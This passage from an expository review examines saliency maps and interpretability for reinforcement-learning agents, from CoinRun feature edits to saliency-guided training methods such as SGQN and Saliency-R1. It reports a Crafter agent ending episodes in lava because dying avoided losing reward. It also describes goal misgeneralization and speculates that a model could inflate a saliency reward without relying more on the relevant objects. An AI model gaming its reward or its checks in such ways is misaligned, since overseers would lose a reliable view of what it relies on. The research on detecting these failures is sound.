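| Without left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The predictions came true. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map, because the edit could easily have had no effect or damaged the agent's play in general. Failures from enemies moving right also increased in one case, but this is not surprising because enemies can change direction.

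The last row shows how incomplete the explanation was. Removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws did. Repeating the edit could raise this only to about 50% without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The test also doesn't confirm every detail of the attribution. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature contributed positively to the value estimate in one place and negatively right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect correlated features are responsible. If the end of a level should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

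### Varied training and readable features

Hilton and colleagues also tried to draw what the features detect, using gradient ascent from random noise. Beyond the first layer they got only shapeless clouds of colour. They tried varying the random shifts, penalising extreme colours, changing the objective, and retraining the agent on noisy images or randomly generated characters, but none of these helped. They think the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the few kinds of image in the game but respond unpredictably to other images, which make up most of what gradient ascent searches.

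They generalise this in their diversity hypothesis, which is that understandable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction, such as edges or objects, if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but not what they look like, and the features that the researchers could understand detected objects. To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on different numbers of game levels, with two agents for each number, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table gives averages.

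| Training levels | New levels completed | Understandable features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so a lack of skill on familiar levels does not explain why the features were hard to understand. The agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps were left, using irrelevant background objects.

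The judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features understandable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from the value curves, and they stopped judging once they considered the trend clear. Hilton and colleagues describe their hypothesis as highly unproven, but the increase in understandable features between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is too large for these problems to explain easily.

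### Value maps and the choice of action

In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the coin in random places after training. Their agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end.

They applied the 2013 gradient calculation to the state value and blurred the resulting maps. The signs of the derivatives were hard to interpret, so they used only the magnitudes. The wall at the end was at least as bright as the coin. From the maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall appeared more important, and the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin gave a clearer answer. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

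To test whether this means the agent runs right because it values being at the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had evidently learned to move right, even though the value estimate had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. Even a perfectly faithful value map would therefore have given the wrong reason for the agent's movement, so an explanation of an action has to start from the policy.

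The experiment also suggests a remedy, since placing the coin at random positions in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

### Predictions about edited states

Researchers can also test explanations without making a map. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a symbolic description of its surroundings, so researchers can easily add or remove a single object. Before computing any values, they wrote down which version of a state the agent should value most.

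The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so a state with both should have a higher value than a state with only one or neither. This was true in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% if the four values were in random order. A saliency map with one number for the diamond cannot show that the diamond matters only in combination with the pickaxe. A ripe plant, which the agent can eat, had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. In 82.3% of cases, nearby water mattered most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health, as it should.

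The tests support the claim that the value network's estimates depend on the right combinations of objects. Naderi and colleagues go further and interpret the results as evidence that the network contains a model of the world, but a network could learn this dependence from rewards without being able to predict what happens next.

The value estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. In Crafter, losing health reduces the agent's reward, but dying in lava does not. Just before the agent entered the lava, the estimate was negative in 72% of cases, which suggests that ending the game was better for its total reward than playing on. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. This change in behaviour supports the explanation more strongly than the estimates alone.

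### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues still used saliency maps, but in experiments that measured each object's total saliency, averaged over a set of frames. For their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, they weighted the map of each unit in the last hidden layer by that unit's relevance to the output. They used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in an object's share of the saliency had to come from changes in the network's weights.

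In Breakout, they compared A2C and PPO with DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. At first, saliency in all four agents moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved. Later, saliency in DQN and QR-DQN shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of the total, compared with about 20% in A2C and PPO. This difference could not be seen from the scores alone, since PPO, A2C and QR-DQN reached similar ones.

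If the bricks matter that much to DQN and QR-DQN, changing their colour should harm these agents most. Both agents lost nearly all their reward after the change, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any agent.

The researchers suspected that the cause was the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN partly learn from, which might give more weight to rare arrangements of bricks. With a small store, the share of saliency on the bricks fell from about 60% to about 25%, and DQN agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the store is probably not the whole explanation there.

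Another experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball affected the reward, and in the other both did. Saliency was higher on the first ball for agents in the first variant, and higher on the second ball for agents in the second. When agents could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one with more saliency, and swapping the colours made no difference. Agents in the first variant still sometimes went for the second ball, though it did not affect their reward, which matches the saliency that remained on it.

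### Where the saliency methods agreed

Beylier and colleagues found the same main differences between agents when they switched to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or a perturbation method, but the amount of saliency on an object often depended on the method.

| Finding with layer-wise relevance propagation | Other methods |
|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN have high saliency on the bricks | All three agree |
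| A2C and PPO have low saliency on the bricks | SmoothGrad shows more than the others |
| The favoured ball in Pong depends on the rewards | All three agree, but the difference is smaller |
| The agent's score in Pong has little saliency | All three show more |
| Most saliency in Pong lies on objects | All three put over 60% on the background |

The researchers suspect that the noisier maps spread saliency from one object to its neighbours, for example from a paddle near the top wall to the score above it. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces sharper maps, which make objects easier to measure but are not necessarily more faithful, since a network's output may well depend on the background.

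An object's share also depends partly on its size. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong increased its share even before training. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing a ball with a wall of bricks in one agent. Agreement between the four methods is also limited evidence, because they all examined the same hidden layer and could agree on what that layer responds to even if the agent's choices used only part of it. The recoloured bricks are better evidence of what the agents needed.

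The evidence is weaker in their last experiment, with a simulated arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the network relied more on the arm's own position and movement than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where to reach, so they trained others with buttons that moved. The new agents had more saliency on the buttons than the original ones (p = 0.009). Plain gradients showed a similar but non-significant difference, and the researchers didn't try the remaining methods because training took several days.

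The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they still reach for the old positions.

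## Can gradient maps be used to train better agents?

At the end of their 2013 paper, Simonyan and colleagues said they planned to build saliency maps into network training. Researchers in reinforcement learning later tried something similar, because agents that learn from pixels often fail when only the look of a task changes. DQN agents, for example, lost nearly all their reward when the bricks in Breakout changed colour. An agent may learn to rely on background details that happen to accompany progress during training, a problem called observational overfitting. If a gradient map shows which pixels the agent's value estimate depends on, training could make the estimate depend more on those pixels and less on the rest.

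### Saliency-guided Q-networks

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called SGQN. They added it to soft actor-critic, a common method for continuous actions whose critic estimates Q(s,a) instead of V(s). The agent receives three stacked colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. Training adds four steps:

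1. Compute the gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to the frames s.
2. Keep the highest 5% of the values, or 2% in tasks with small objects. This gives a mask M with ones at these positions and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply the frames by the mask, run the value network again, and add λ(Q(s,a) − Q(s ⊙ M,a))² to the usual loss, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ sets the strength.
4. At every second update, blend the frames with a random photograph and train the network to predict the original mask from the blended frames.

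The masking loss in step 3 penalises the network if its estimate changes when the pixels outside the mask are removed. Step 4 trains the early layers to find the important pixels among distractions. SGQN uses the mask only in the training losses, and the agent acts on the whole image. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) incorrectly describes SGQN as multiplying the image by the mask before passing it to the policy.

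The method works with any kind of saliency map, but the experiments used guided backpropagation instead of the plain gradient. Bertoin and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on five simulated tasks, such as walking on two legs and catching a ball in a cup, always with the same background. They then tested the agents with videos in the background. In the harder version, the videos also replaced the ground and the shadows. The table shows average scores, which can reach about 1000.

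| Agent | Training background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the masking loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best earlier method, SVEA, averaged 468 on the hard videos. It trains the value network on both original and altered frames but uses no masks.

Part of SGQN's gain comes from better learning, since the ordinary agent did poorly even with the training background. But SGQN also kept much more of its own training score on the hard videos. It kept 80%, compared with 46% and 40% for the agents with one addition and 23% for the ordinary agent. Together, the two additions raised the hard-video score by 621 points, more than the 485 points they gained separately. This fits the paper's claim that sharper masks and better features reinforce each other.

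It is less clear why the masks help. Guided backpropagation partly reproduces the image regardless of what the network has learned, so the masks may have worked by keeping edges and high-contrast objects rather than the pixels that matter for the value. Masks from an untrained network or an edge detector would test this, but the ablations don't include them. The researchers also chose the percentage of pixels to keep by looking at example masks, so the method includes some human knowledge of where the object is. Keeping 5% instead of 2% lowered the hard-video score from 569 to 457 in a pole-balancing task, but made almost no difference in the ball task.

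The results with a simulated robot arm were mixed. When the arm had to reach for a red disc, new colours and textures lowered SGQN's score from 31.8 to 24.9 on average, while SVEA's fell from 32.2 to −6.1. But when the arm had to put a peg into a box, SGQN's score fell from 183.9 in training to −72.0 in one of the three new settings, the lowest score of the four methods tested.

### When the network chooses its own mask

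SGQN is circular, because the value network selects the pixels and training then makes it rely on them more. Suppose x₁ is a pixel on the walker's body, x₂ is a background pixel, and the two are always equal during training. The correct value is 4x₁, and the network estimates

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Any weights that add up to 4 give perfect predictions. If the mask keeps only the pixel with the larger weight, weights of (3, 1) give a penalty of x₂², and training moves them to (4, 0). Training moves weights of (1, 3) to (0, 4) instead. This second agent also predicts perfectly in training and has an equally clean map, but it depends entirely on the background.

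Bertoin and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix. They expect the first masks to be almost random, because an untrained network's gradients are. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a random selection should still be enough to estimate the value. As the usual value loss makes the estimates more accurate, the maps become sharper. In their view, the masking loss only helps to choose between value functions that fit the rewards about equally well.

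This explains why an agent can still learn after a bad first mask, but not why the mask should end up on the body. The researchers point out that many value functions can fit the training data while relying on different pixels, and that few of these will generalise. The two-pixel case is extreme, since a real background is usually much less useful than the body for predicting future reward. Guided backpropagation also tends to redraw the image, so the first masks probably covered part of the body already, which may have helped. Starting from deliberately wrong masks would test how well the method can recover.

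### Later methods with gradient masks

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called SCPL. It applies the masking loss to both original and altered frames, again with guided backpropagation, and trains the policy to act similarly on both. It also trains the network to predict rewards and the features of the next frame. SCPL averaged 853 on the hard videos. Soft actor-critic with only SCPL's value losses added averaged 733, compared with 468 for SVEA. Since SVEA also trains on original and altered frames, the masks probably explain much of that difference.

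In the same study, SGQN averaged 42.0 on three robot tasks with the most heavily changed textures, compared with 46.7 for SVEA and 65.1 for SCPL. SGQN's advantage on the video backgrounds therefore did not carry over to these tasks.

In 2026 the group used gradient masks for another kind of generalisation, in which an agent learns from recordings without rewards and then has to perform new tasks without further training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, call this method SRCP. It relies on successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted sums of certain features φ of future states. If the reward for a task is approximately φ · z for some list of weights z, then

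Q = ψ · z.

For example, if φ consists of forward speed and height, and a policy has successor features of (5, 8), its value is 5 when the reward is speed and 8 when the reward is height. For a new task, the agent only has to estimate z from 10,000 examples with rewards.

SRCP trains the network as follows:

1. Pick a random z and compute the gradient of ψ · z with respect to the screen.
2. Keep the pixels with the largest gradients and mask out the rest.
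3. Train the encoder, the part of the network that turns screens into features, on two predictions: the next screen's features from the current features and the action, and the action from the features of both screens.
4. Repeat both predictions with the masked version of the current screen, and add their errors to the loss with a weight β.
5. Train the successor features and the policy on the encoder's output.

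The mask still comes from the network's own value estimate, but the encoder also has to predict recorded actions, which would be difficult if the mask hid the moving body. Training therefore doesn't rely on the value estimate alone.

Sun and colleagues tested SRCP on 16 tasks with four recorded datasets. It averaged 453 on the walker tasks, compared with 401 for the best other method there. The corresponding averages were 355 and 266 on a four-legged robot, and 543 and 454 on a running "cheetah". On a robot arm, SRCP was only one point ahead, at 41 to 40.

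The best evidence about the masks comes from changing β in the walker tasks on one dataset. The average score was 341 with β = 0, 439 with β = 0.5 and 396 with β = 1. Without either kind of prediction it was 345, so predictions from whole screens alone brought no gain, and the improvement came from adding the masked ones. On the cheetah tasks, removing this part of the training changed the average only from 602 to 600.

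These experiments mostly test new tasks, not new backgrounds. When Sun and colleagues added video backgrounds to the walker tasks, SRCP averaged 160, compared with 84 for HILP, the method it builds on. Each method scored roughly a third of its average on clean backgrounds across the four datasets. SRCP's lead with video backgrounds may therefore mostly reflect its better performance on clean ones.

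### Maps from other sources

Several newer methods train with saliency maps that do not come from the policy's own gradients. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) obtains its maps from a vision-language model. It trains a policy to imitate an expert and penalises the policy's internal activations outside the marked regions. *DeGuV* (2025) learns its masks from depth images, which are more stable than colour images when the training images are altered. Such maps reduce the circularity but are less informative about the policy.

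Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward a vision-language model directly for its saliency map. They work out how much each image patch contributes to the score of each generated word through the model's attention layers, and discard negative contributions. To trace the final answer back to the image, they multiply the attention weights from image to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer. The saliency reward is the share of the resulting map inside a box that marks the relevant part of the image:

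reward = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image.

The model also receives rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. For each question it generates eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient or perturbation maps may be more faithful, but their map needs no extra passes through the network. In a deletion test on image captions, removing the 5% of pixels their map ranked most salient lowered a normalised measure of the model's confidence to 71.0, compared with 86.2 when Grad-CAM ranked the pixels. But they ran this test on the original model, and training with the reward could change how faithful the map is. For example, a model might raise its saliency score by writing more about objects in the box without relying more on those objects for its answer. Gong and colleagues report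 that the method also improved overall task performance, which is harder to achieve just by writing more about those objects.

### A better map without better generalisation

The main objection to all such training is that a network can learn to produce a pleasing map without a matching change in what it relies on. Suppose a score includes the term

5 × (max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.6)),

where x is the brightness of a background pixel. This term is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white, and its derivative is zero in both cases. If the training images contain only black and white, a penalty on background gradients finds nothing wrong, even though the score depends on the background. SGQN's masking loss is harder to satisfy because it compares the estimates with and without the background pixels. It would catch this dependence when the pixel is white, but not when the pixel is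 black, since masking a black pixel changes nothing.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the objection on classifiers of chest X-rays. In one experiment, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart in the training data came from one hospital, and in the test data 90% came from another. In the second experiment, the misleading clue for pneumonia was whether the X-ray showed the patient from the front or the back. They compared ordinary training with three methods that use a marked relevant region:

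- GradMask penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores outside the region.
- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises changes in the network's internal activations.
- A simple control trains only on the images with shuffled surroundings.

The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the gradient map and the marked region. AUC measures classification performance, with guessing scoring 0.5 and a perfect classifier scoring 1.

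| Training method | AUC, hospital | Overlap, hospital | AUC, view | Overlap, view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the first experiment, the control had the highest AUC, though its maps did not improve. In the second, GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than chance, while ActDiff classified best with maps slightly worse than those from ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the misleading clues may also lie inside the marked region, and that filters learned there can respond to similar patterns elsewhere. They used small datasets with extreme shifts. In an artificial dataset where the clue was a separate box in a corner, better maps did accompany better classification.

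A similar mismatch occurs among agents. In the SCPL study, Sun and colleagues measured how well each agent's map matched the task-relevant pixels on the hard videos. SVEA and SGQN had almost identical F1 scores, 0.462 and 0.463, although SGQN's average reward was far higher. SGQN also scored higher on a second measure, the AUC of the maps, but only by 0.862 to 0.833. It would have been hard to tell from the maps alone which agent coped better with the new backgrounds.

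Performance under changed conditions is therefore better evidence than the map, especially when training has optimised the map itself. Bertoin and colleagues were aware of this problem and also examined their agents with two methods they had not used in training, occlusion and Guided Grad-CAM. Occlusion is the more independent check, because Guided Grad-CAM contains guided backpropagation. *STAR* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, avoids the problem by using the gradient map only as a check and not in training. It measures how much of the gradient of the policy's action output falls on the object the robot has to handle.
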